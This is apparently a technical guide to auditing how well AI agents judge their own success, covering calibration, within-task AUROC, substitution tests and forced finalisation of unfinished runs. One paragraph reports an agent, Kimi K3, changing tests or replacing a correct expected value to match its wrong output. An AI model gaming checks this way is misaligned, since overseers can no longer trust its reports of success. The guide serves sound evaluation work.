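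A model can improve its calibration by lowering all its estimates equally, without getting better at recognising failure. Suppose it succeeds in 30% of runs but gives every run an 80% chance of success. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate shrinks the gap between confidence and success from 50 points to 30, but the estimates still don't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Subtracting 20 points only from the failed runs would rank every success above every failure.

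Kaddour and colleagues separated these effects by comparing how far confidence fell on failed and successful attempts:

| | Fall on failed attempts | Fall on successful attempts | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points | 0.09 |

GPT became less confident about everything. Looking for bugs gave a calibration error of 0.30, while Platt scaling of its ordinary reviews gave 0.01. The lower error is less impressive than it sounds because the ordinary review scores barely rank the runs. Recalibrating such scores gives every run an estimate close to the base rate, and a constant base-rate estimate has almost no calibration error.

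Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, as expected if they had found real faults. In one task, one of the models gave a failed one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of being correct in an ordinary review. Its estimate was only 25% in the bug-finding review, which found that another part of the code would still leave the new field out of the results. But neither model's difference between failures and successes was statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 successful attempts to compare.

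Claude's estimates during the work show that good calibration can be misleading. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Halfway through, its calibration error was 0.19, lower than after the bug-finding review, because its falling confidence happened to be near its true success rate. But its AUROC was 0.52, so its estimates were barely better than chance at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Its confidence also fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points).

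### Task difficulty that looks like self-knowledge

Verdicts with high precision and high kappa may still reflect only how hard each task is. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at each of ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Both succeed on nine of the ten attempts at each easy task and two of the ten at each hard task. Model A marks all 100 easy runs as successful and none of the 100 hard ones, while Model B marks some of each as successful.

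| | Certified, correct | Certified, wrong | Uncertified, correct | Uncertified, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy tasks | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, hard tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Model B, easy tasks | 78 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Model B, hard tasks | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Total for either model | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

Both models have a precision of 90%, against a base rate of 55%. Their verdicts match the outcomes in 85% of runs, and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.70. But Model B often distinguishes good attempts at a task from bad ones, while Model A never does, because it gives all ten attempts the same verdict.

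Shuffling the verdicts within each task reveals the difference. It keeps the number of certified runs for every task but breaks any link between a verdict and its own run. On average, the precision after shuffling is

shuffled precision = Σ (*k<sub>t</sub>* × *r<sub>t</sub>*) / Σ *k<sub>t</sub>*,

where *k<sub>t</sub>* is the number of certified attempts at task *t* and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the share of all attempts at that task that are correct. For Model A this is 100 × 0.9 / 100, or 90%. For Model B it is (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2) / 100, or 76%.

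The lift then splits into a part from knowing the task and a part from knowing the run:

lift = (shuffled precision − base rate) + (precision − shuffled precision).

All 35 points of Model A's lift come from the task, while 21 of Model B's come from the task and 14 from the run. To test whether those 14 points could be luck, the auditor can repeat the shuffle several thousand times and count how often the shuffled precision reaches 90%.

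AUROC over all the runs is 0.85 for both models, so it doesn't show the difference between them. In this example, only 250 of the 9,900 pairs of runs it compares come from the same task. In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. Within-task AUROC fixes this by comparing only attempts by the same model at the same task.

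In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far AUROC over all runs can differ from AUROC within tasks, using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. A predictor that used only the agent's success rate on other attempts at each task had an AUROC of 0.97 over all runs and 0.50 within tasks. They also checked their method by shuffling outcomes among attempts at the same task, which should bring within-task AUROC to 0.50. One of their four settings deviated from that value, so they drew no formal conclusion about it.

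A within-task comparison needs tasks with both successful and failed attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability *q*, then *r* attempts produce both outcomes with probability 1 − *q<sup>r</sup>* − (1 − *q*)*<sup>r</sup>*. At a 90% success rate, this probability is 18% with two attempts, 41% with five and 65% with ten. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, 22% to 41% of model-task pairs had both outcomes.

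The auditor should also repeat the shuffle without the runs that hit a limit, because those runs can make verdicts look informative within a task too.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separated these two kinds of information to find out what an agent learns when training rewards accurate confidence. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At each step, it wrote an action and its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed.

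The model made six attempts at each training task. The outcome, *Y*, was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each stated confidence *c* earned a reward based on

1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals *p*. Hathidara trained four versions with variations on this reward, and the table gives their confidence over the first three steps of each attempt.

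| AUROC over the first three steps | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The overall gain was statistically significant for all four versions and seems to come from recognising hard tasks earlier. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on an action, overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while AUROC within tasks stayed near chance.

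Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The evidence against a within-task gain is weaker because those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks and could easily have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, another text game, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole attempt. Hathidara could not determine whether the early gain came from the confidence reward or from the agent learning to write its confidence in the required format.

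The study also tested a score based only on the number of steps taken so far. This score had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the untrained agent's confidence (0.74), because long attempts tend to fail. Auditors who evaluate confidence during a run should also compare it with this step count.

### Evidence that some judgements depend on the run

Other studies have found more informative judgements at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of these confidence ratings was at most 0.60 halfway through the run and 0.85 at the end.

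If confidence had reflected only how hard the question looked, it should have been about as informative halfway through as at the end. Question difficulty could still explain some of the rise, since an agent is more likely to find a clear answer to an easy question. Li and colleagues therefore repeated part of their analysis within groups of questions of similar difficulty. In each group, confidence was only weakly related to correctness before the agent's last change of search direction, and more strongly related afterwards.

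These results may differ from those of Kaddour and colleagues' reviews because the evidence differed. The search agents judged an answer after reading pages that could support or contradict it, whereas the code reviewers had a patch they couldn't run. The tasks and models also differed, so nobody has yet isolated the cause.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, controlled for difficulty in another way. They tested four models on nine benchmarks and measured a question's difficulty for one model by how often the other three succeeded. Among runs on questions of equal difficulty, the model's stated confidence still separated correct from wrong attempts with an AUROC of about 0.74.

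That is good evidence that confidence reflects more than the difficulty that models share. It could still reflect difficulty specific to one model, for example if a model's confidence is lower on a kind of geometry problem it often gets wrong. Repeated attempts at the same problem by the same model would control for that.

### Presenting known wrong results

A substitution test keeps the task the same and changes the result. The auditor shows the model results known to be correct or wrong, without saying who produced them, and asks for a verdict in the usual way. If the model accepts wrong results for a task about as often as correct ones, its verdict is a guess based on the task, not a check of the result. Unlike a shuffle, this test also works for tasks that the model always solves or always fails.

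Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Verification Mirage* with six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, the models accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones. The researchers then collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge all of them, without showing which model had given each one.

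All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of comparable errors of its own at the low end of that range, and about 93% at the high end.

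The models probably found the same wrong answer plausible again. When they solved the question again without seeing the earlier answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. They were probably not favouring their own work as such, since they did not know who had written an answer.

Jin and colleagues also kept the answer and replaced the image with a similar one. Of the answers the models had accepted with the original image, they still accepted 66.4% of the wrong ones and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some of these answers may also have been right for the new image, but the similar percentages suggest that the models' use of the image did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

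These were small models working with images, so the acceptance rates may not apply to current agents. In a related test of stronger models, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini was worst at rejecting wrong solutions when it had written them itself. All three models caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. An auditor who tests a model on a weaker model's errors will therefore overestimate how well the model checks its own work.

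For agents, the wrong result may be a folder of files or the state of a computer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a way to recover such states from the runs of ten command-line agents. For each run, language models located the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result.

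The agents nearly always tested this first solution. Their tests exposed a fault in 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, but a pass was still informative, because these rates imply that only about 31% of all first solutions were correct. Luo and colleagues graded the agents' own solutions without substituting others, so part of the link between passing and being correct may still reflect difficulty. An auditor could use the same replay method to show an agent a failed solution from another attempt.

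A test may fail to check a verdict because the agent has built its own misunderstanding into the test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected result. In 12% of the failed submissions the paper examined, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the discrepancy. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

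A substitution test should also include correct results that look different from the model's own, because an agent may reject a wrong result for a bad reason. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied agents that write programs to check solutions. Some of these programs rejected any fix outside certain parts of the code, although the task didn't require this. They rejected wrong fixes as intended, and the agents' own tests never tried a correct fix outside those parts.

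### When knowing the hard tasks is enough

An operator who only has to decide which finished work to accept may not need a check of each run. If the operator accepts the runs that Model A certified in the example, 90% of the accepted work is correct, and a person can take over the hard tasks.

Knowing which tasks are hard also helps allocate a fixed budget. In simulations, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that choosing how much of the budget to give each task worked better than stopping individual runs that looked likely to fail. Early stopping became worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

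A prediction about the task is most useful before the run. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if a monitor only recognises hard tasks and stops them after 20,000 tokens, a filter could have rejected those tasks before the run used any tokens.

Such predictions do little to help choose between attempts at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated restarting runs that a monitor scored as unpromising. In the best case, this solved 2 percentage points more tasks than restarting runs at random, almost entirely because it avoided restarting runs on easy tasks. Letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower cost than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 configurations. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), scores based on agreement between an agent's repeated answers predicted success with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, but the methods that used these scores solved the same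 11 of 30 tasks as the agent did without them.

Verdicts based on difficulty can also become unreliable without warning. Suppose a change to the software that Model A operates cuts its success rate on easy-looking tasks from 90% to 50%. Model A would still certify all of them, so its precision would fall to 50%. Model B's precision on those tasks would be about 81% if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

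## How to run forced finalisation

In question-answering tasks, a run that the model does not certify often ends without an answer. Benchmarks usually score such a run as wrong, which is fair for measuring what the user received. This scoring is circular in an audit of verdicts, since the run counts as wrong only because the model did not certify it. Forced finalisation supplies the missing answers so the auditor can grade them too.

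### What happens if unanswered runs count as wrong

Suppose a model has up to 20 rounds for each of 200 questions. It declares the goal reached in 120 runs, and 90 of those answers are correct. The other 80 runs end without an answer. The table compares an audit that scores all 80 as wrong with two possible results of forcing a final answer in those runs.

| | All 80 scored as wrong | Forcing gives 24 correct answers | Forcing gives 58 correct answers |
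|---|---|---|---|
| Certified: correct / wrong | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 |
| Uncertified: correct / wrong | 0 / 80 | 24 / 56 | 58 / 22 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Forced accuracy | not measured | 30% | 73% |
| Base rate | 45% | 57% | 74% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 35% | 58% |
| Agreement | 85% | 73% | 56% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

In the first column, recall is 100% by construction, because this scoring rule does not allow an uncertified run to be correct. Agreement is inflated for the same reason, since all 80 uncertified runs count as matches. If forcing reveals *c* correct answers, then

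agreement = (90 + 80 − *c*) / 200,

so each one lowers agreement by half a point. Precision stays the same because it depends only on the certified runs.

If 24 forced answers are correct, the verdict separates good runs from bad ones, since 75% of certified answers are correct compared with 30% of forced ones. If 58 are correct, the gap is only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +15. The first column can't be used to tell these two cases apart. In the second case, a model that certified 120 runs at random would still have 100% recall and about 84% agreement if the auditor scored the rest as wrong.

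### Partial verification in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call partial verification, when only patients who test positive get the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

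Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represent 400 people. Scaling up both groups gives about 67 cases among people with an abnormal scan and 50 among those with a normal one, so recall is about 67/117, or 57%, rather than 91%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this error in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

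Medical studies usually leave unverified patients out, while agent benchmarks usually score unanswered runs as wrong. Both choices inflate recall, but the first raises the false-positive rate and the second lowers it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that verifying only the positives makes a test seem to raise more false alarms than it does. If the auditor left out the 80 unanswered runs, the false-positive rate would be 100%, because every remaining wrong run is certified. Scoring them as wrong gives 27%, which is too low in both of the cases above.

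An auditor can also use the medical correction after forcing only a random sample of the uncertified runs. If 6 of 20 forced answers are correct, forcing all 80 uncertified runs would give about 24 correct answers, and the estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 24), or 79%. Because the sample is so small, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%.

Cronin and Vickers show that such estimates can change sharply when the sample contains few missed cases. In their example, finding one missed case instead of two among the 40 biopsies raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it found no missed cases; finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. Doctors have to accept this uncertainty because a biopsy is too invasive to perform on every patient. A forced answer usually takes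 one more model call, so an auditor can normally force an answer in every run.

### Forcing an answer when the budget ends

The simpler procedure forces every uncertified run at the point where it stopped:

1. Save the model's last verdict and the reason the run ended.
2. Disable every action except giving a final answer, and tell the model so. The harness built by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, announces that search is unavailable for this turn and that "the only available action is finish[answer]".
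3. Request the answer in the same words in every run.
4. Grade forced and certified answers with the same check, without telling the grader which are which.
5. Store the forced answer apart from the original record and label it as forced.

Using a different check for forced answers would repeat another error from studies of medical tests, differential verification, in which patients who test negative get a different definitive test from those who test positive. A gap between forced and unforced answers could then come from the difference in checks.

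The label in the last step matters because some harnesses force answers in ordinary use. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave search agents up to 20 rounds with tools, then removed the tools and asked for a final answer. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pushes a model towards its most promising line of search as the budget shrinks, so that it answers before the budget runs out. Neither answer is a "goal reached" verdict. If the log marks every answer as certified, precision will include answers that the model gave only because it had no other action.

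The auditor should not tell the model in advance that it will have to answer, unless users will see the same notice. A model told about a deadline may delay its answer until then, and Zhang and colleagues found that some models did so when the prompt stated the budget.

Forcing an answer at the end of a run supplies the missing counts, so the auditor can calculate the base rate, recall and kappa. These measures can't show whether the model judged its own work. The 80 uncertified runs are on questions that the model could not settle within 20 rounds. Those questions are probably harder than the ones in the 120 certified runs, which alone could explain why only 30% of the forced answers are correct. If the model attempts each question several times, the auditor can compare certified and forced answers to the same question. Copying a run removes the difference in difficulty more directly.

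### Copying a run partway through

In forced finalisation, the harness duplicates an unfinished run, then makes one copy answer immediately and lets the other continue. Both copies start with the same question and history, so neither has an easier task.

1. Choose the copying point by a rule set in advance, such as "after round 10" or "after five useless search results in a row".
2. At that point, save the conversation, the remaining budget and the state of anything the agent can change. For a search agent with read-only tools, the conversation is usually enough.
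3. In one copy, allow only a final answer and grade it.
4. Let the other copy run to its normal end, and force an answer there if the model still has not certified one.
5. Compare the two results for each run.

Suppose that after round 10 the model has certified 90 of the 200 runs and its verdict on the other 110 is "continue". For each of these 110 runs, the auditor makes one copy answer at once and lets another continue. The copies that answer at once get 33 right. Of the copies that continue, 30 reach a certified answer, and 21 of these are correct. The other 80 end uncertified, and forcing them to answer gives 24 more correct answers, so continuing produces 45 in total.

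| | Correct after continuing | Wrong after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at round 10 | 27 | 6 |
| Wrong at round 10 | 18 | 59 |

Continuing turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones. If continuing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So "continue" was a good verdict on average, even though the model ended most of these runs without certifying an answer.

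That conclusion depends on the forced answer at the end. Without it, continuing would have delivered only the 21 correct certified answers, and answering at round 10 would have been better. An auditor who wants to know how the harness performs in use should also report the result without the forced answer.

The copying rule must use only information available when the run is copied. If the auditor waited to see how the runs ended and copied only the 80 that stayed uncertified, the comparison would omit all 30 runs in which continuing led to a certified answer.

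Copies made at different rounds also need separate analysis. To test whether agents stop because their searches keep failing, Zhang and colleagues first compared how often agents answered after long and short strings of failed results. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had found, scored 0.50 on this measure, because long strings of failures can occur only late in a run. The same agent scored zero when they compared histories at the same step.

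Asking a model for a verdict or an estimate can change what it does next, so Zhang and colleagues asked in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded. They asked whether the latest result was useful and, separately, how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued or if it answered now. The same method lets an auditor compare a model's reasons for continuing with what continuing achieves.

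The result from a single pair of copies depends partly on luck, because most models give varying answers to the same prompt. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the chance of success at a given point as the share of runs that would succeed if many continued from the same history. Running several copies of each kind gives an estimate of that chance for an individual run. With one copy of each kind, only the totals over many runs are reliable.

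### Comparing certified, forced and no-work accuracy

A correct forced answer does not prove that the run found anything, because the model may have known the answer from training. The auditor therefore also needs to measure how accurately the model answers without doing any work. *InteractComp* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous search questions, includes an "answer-only" setting with one round and no searching. Pagadala and colleagues had each model answer every question once without evidence.

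The no-work answers must cover the same questions as the forced answers. In the example, the auditor should use only the 80 questions that the model did not certify, because no-work accuracy over all 200 would probably be higher. The no-work answers must also come from a new attempt. Pagadala and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly without evidence, which suits their study of how models recover from errors. If an auditor reused those wrong answers as a baseline, no-work accuracy would be zero by design, although the model might get some of the questions right on a second try.

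| Certified accuracy (precision) | Forced accuracy | No-work accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 10% | The verdicts separate good runs from bad ones, and the work produced some correct answers that the model did not certify |
| 75% | 30% | 30% | The verdicts separate good runs from bad ones, but the work in the uncertified runs added nothing |
| 75% | 73% | 10% | The work usually produced the answer, but the model often failed to certify it |
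| 75% | 73% | 70% | The model could answer most of the uncertified questions without working, so they reveal little about its search |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | The run made the answers worse, for example through misleading search results, or the forcing prompt is faulty |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | The work helps, but the verdicts carry no information |
| 30% | 60% | any | Certified answers are worse than uncertified ones, so the log and the grader need checking first |

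The gap between certified and forced accuracy measures how informative the verdict is, while the gap between forced and no-work accuracy measures how much the unfinished work contributed. Neither gap controls for question difficulty, so a model that certifies easy questions and never inspects its answers could still produce the results in the first row.

### Prompts and unusable answers

Small details of the forcing prompt can reduce the number of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' prompt showed the required format as finish[answer], and models often returned the word "answer". This happened 2,628 times in the copies that had to answer at once. The researchers rebuilt each conversation and asked once more, using fixed wording, for a real answer. The smaller models had produced 3,834 placeholders, including these but excluding two of the other conditions the researchers repaired. The second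 request produced real answers in 3,254 of these cases, and 545 of those answers were correct. Using a worked example instead of a template can prevent some placeholders, but the auditor should still search for them before grading.

The request should not suggest an answer either. Pagadala and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b text that contained the right answer. When a user also insisted on a wrong answer and asked for confirmation, the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, and the share of cases in which it said it could not answer rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. A forcing prompt such as "Confirm that the answer is 1932" would therefore partly measure how the model responds to pressure.

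Whether the prompt allows "I don't know" changes what the audit measures. A prompt that requires a best guess tests whether the model could produce the right answer. If the model may abstain, it must also judge whether it knows enough before it answers, and the auditor misses some guesses that would have been correct. Requiring a guess and asking separately for the model's confidence shows the auditor both what the model would answer and how sure it is.

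Some models return nothing even when answering is the only option. In Pagadala and colleagues' study, 118 of 203 completed runs with the model Nemotron had no usable answer. Of those, 92 were empty, and another 23 had the answer line in bold type, which the scoring program did not accept. The other model in that part of the study, Qwen3.5, gave no usable answer in 50 of 199 runs. None of those 50 was empty, but 31 ended in repetitive text.

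An empty reply doesn't show that the model lacked the answer. Suppose 20 of the 80 forced replies in the example are empty and 24 of the other 60 are correct. Forced accuracy is then 30% across all replies but 40% across the non-empty ones. The number of missed successes could be from 24 to 44, which would put agreement between 73% and 63%. An audit should report both ranges along with the number of empty replies.

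One way to get more answers is to write the start of the model's reply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, replayed the transcripts of runs that had hit the step limit and began each reply with the tag that marks an answer, so that only an answer could follow. This recovered an answer from about 93% of the empty runs. Because the model cannot reason before it answers, this method may lower its accuracy on questions that need several steps.

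Wang and colleagues warn that recovered answers can change which system ranks first. They applied the procedure to only some of the systems they compared, which they say limits comparisons between them. Partway through the project, they also added a rule that requests a final answer once a run fills 90% of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Without such reserved space, the longest runs may have no room left for the forcing prompt.

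A grader can fail an answer because of its form even when the model found the right information. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu et al., 2026) lists typical errors that search agents make after an adequate search, such as answering "yes" instead of "no", giving an incomplete name, or giving a date when the question asked for a place. Forced answers may contain more of these errors because the model had not prepared to finish. Checking some of the failed forced answers by hand will show whether form explains part of the gap.

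### Correct answers by chance

A forced guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In Zhang and colleagues' second set of tasks, the model had to label factual claims as supported or refuted, with equal numbers of each. If all 80 uncertified questions in the example were of this kind, guessing would produce about 40 correct answers.

Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability *g* of guessing correctly. Forced accuracy *f* is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*, which gives

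*k* = (*f* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

With 58 of 80 correct and *g* = 0.5, *k* is (0.725 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 45%. The model would have answered about 36 questions correctly without guessing and another 22 by guessing. The same correction lowers certified accuracy from 75% to 50%, so the gap between the two groups doubles from 2.5 to 5 points. Accuracy on two-way questions therefore understates how well a verdict separates questions the model can answer from those it can only guess.

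The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses correctly 50% of the time. Misleading search results could lower that accuracy, and a habit of saying "yes" raises it if most of the correct answers are "yes". No-work accuracy on the same questions is a better baseline because it includes the effect of such habits.

### Runs that the budget cut off

If a run reaches round 20 with the verdict "continue", we know only that the model had not certified an answer by then. It might have done so at round 21. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In a medical trial, for example, the survival time of a patient who is still alive at the end is censored, because only its minimum is known.

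A "blocked" verdict differs from hitting the limit because the model itself decided that it could not go on. Suppose 60 of the 80 uncertified runs hit the limit and 20 ended with "blocked". If forcing gives 22 correct answers in the first group and 2 in the second, the "blocked" verdicts were right 18 times out of 20. The auditor should report the two groups separately, because the overall forced accuracy of 30% would not show this.

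Raghu and colleagues also distinguish a fixed limit from stops that depend on how the run is going. They studied 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and excluded 192 that ended because the harness could not read the agent's output. The agent causes these errors, and they are probably more common in runs that would fail anyway. Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 hit the 30-step limit and 163 finished after about 10 steps on average.

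Leaving out the 145 would have removed much longer and probably harder runs. Scoring them as failures creates another problem if the audit includes stated confidence, because it rewards low numbers. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of success in a run that the limit cuts off, and the run would in fact have succeeded 30% of the time with more rounds. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is

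0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21.

If the auditor assumes failure, the score is only 0.09, and a stated confidence of 0% would get a perfect score. Raghu and colleagues scored the 145 cut-off runs as failures and described this as a pessimistic approximation. When the chance of success at the cut-off is known, they recommend weighting the two possible outcomes by their probabilities, as in the calculation that gives 0.21. The auditor has to continue some runs past the limit to estimate those probabilities.

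A forced answer cannot replace that continuation, because it shows whether the model could have answered correctly at round 20, not the censored outcome, which is whether it would have succeeded with more time. Doubling the budget for a random sample of the cut-off runs shows how much the limit matters. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of Korean web-search questions, raising the limit from 10 to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4.

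*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) estimated how much of their accuracy several agents would keep under lower search limits. They would keep 86% to 92% with a limit of 20 searches and at least 97% with a limit of 40. The median run used between 14 and 33 searches, depending on the agent. With a limit far below that, most uncertified runs would be unfinished, and the audit would provide little information about the model's judgement.

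### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Forced finalisation can make a cautious model look worse than it is. If wrong answers are costly, it may be right to withhold an answer that has a fair chance of being correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and no answer earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*), which is above zero when

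*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Benchmarks that score a missing answer as wrong add no penalty for a wrong answer, so the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if its probability of being correct is above 50%. This threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The table applies this to the 80 uncertified runs and shows the total score if the model had submitted all its forced answers:

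| Penalty for a wrong answer | 24 correct, 56 wrong | 58 correct, 22 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +24 | +58 |
| 1 | −32 | +36 |
| 3 | −144 | −8 |

With a penalty of 3, withholding all 80 answers would have been better than submitting them all, even if 58 were correct. That does not make the verdicts informative, because the 120 certified answers would score 90 − 3 × 30 = 0, the same as answering nothing. The threshold also applies to each answer separately. Some of the 80 may have had a 95% chance of being correct, but the auditor can find them only if the model's confidence distinguishes them from the rest.

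Any penalty for further work matters too. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues deducted 0.05 points per search and gave 1 point for a correct answer. In the copying example, continuing past round 10 raised correct answers from 33 to 45 out of 110, a gain of 0.11 points per run. With that penalty, continuing would have been worthwhile only if it took no more than about two extra searches per run.

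A model can apply such a threshold only if it has been given the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the prompt and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is the same rule solved for the penalty. An auditor can include that penalty in the instructions for the ordinary run, record the verdict, and then demand a best guess with no penalty. The forced answers show whether the model withheld correct answers in the ordinary run. But a model may not follow a stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt to train models to adapt to different targets, whose developers reported that the models had not learned to change their behaviour with the target.

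## What forced answers and missing verdicts show

An audit counts every correct forced answer as a missed success, but the model may have reached the answer in different ways. It may have found the answer during the run, for example on a page it read in round 4, in which case it should have stopped and certified it. It may have known the answer from training, in which case it could have skipped the work. Or it may have guessed, in which case it may have been right to withhold the answer.

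### Agents with a broken search tool

Forcing an answer can help a lot even when the search found nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues gave agents questions that each require two facts. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts, and the agent could take at most eight actions, including the answer. In one condition the search tool failed throughout, returning only paragraphs from other questions' collections. In four conditions the tool failed for part of the run, and in one it always worked.

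After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether that result was useful for answering the question. When the tool always failed, the models whose judgments they recorded called 97–100% of the results useless. Most of these models kept searching anyway. The table covers those of the 300 questions on which a model judged five results in a row useless.

| Model | Questions with five useless results in a row | Questions the unaided agent then answered |
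|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, also labeled 89% of genuine results useless, so its row is hard to interpret. The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 5, stopped more readily than most but still ran out of actions on 29 of 65 comparable questions.

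The researchers then added a rule to the harness that removed the search actions after five useless results in a row, so the model could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 114 of its 284 questions correctly, or 40%.

For the three smallest models, Zhang and colleagues compared two continuations of the same run, either forcing the model to answer after the fifth useless result or letting it continue freely. They used four kinds of source, including some that worked. The forced answer was correct in 15–17% of cases, depending on the model, and the continued run was correct in 0.5–6.5%. Of the 610 cases with Llama-3.1-8B, 96 were correct only when the model was forced to answer, and 2 only when it continued.

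The continued runs did badly mainly because they ended without an answer. The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counts as wrong. Another version stated both and allowed answers from memory. The next table gives average success over the six conditions.

| Model | Basic prompt | Forced after five useless results | Told the limit and the scoring |
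|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 24% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 47% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 57% | 58% |

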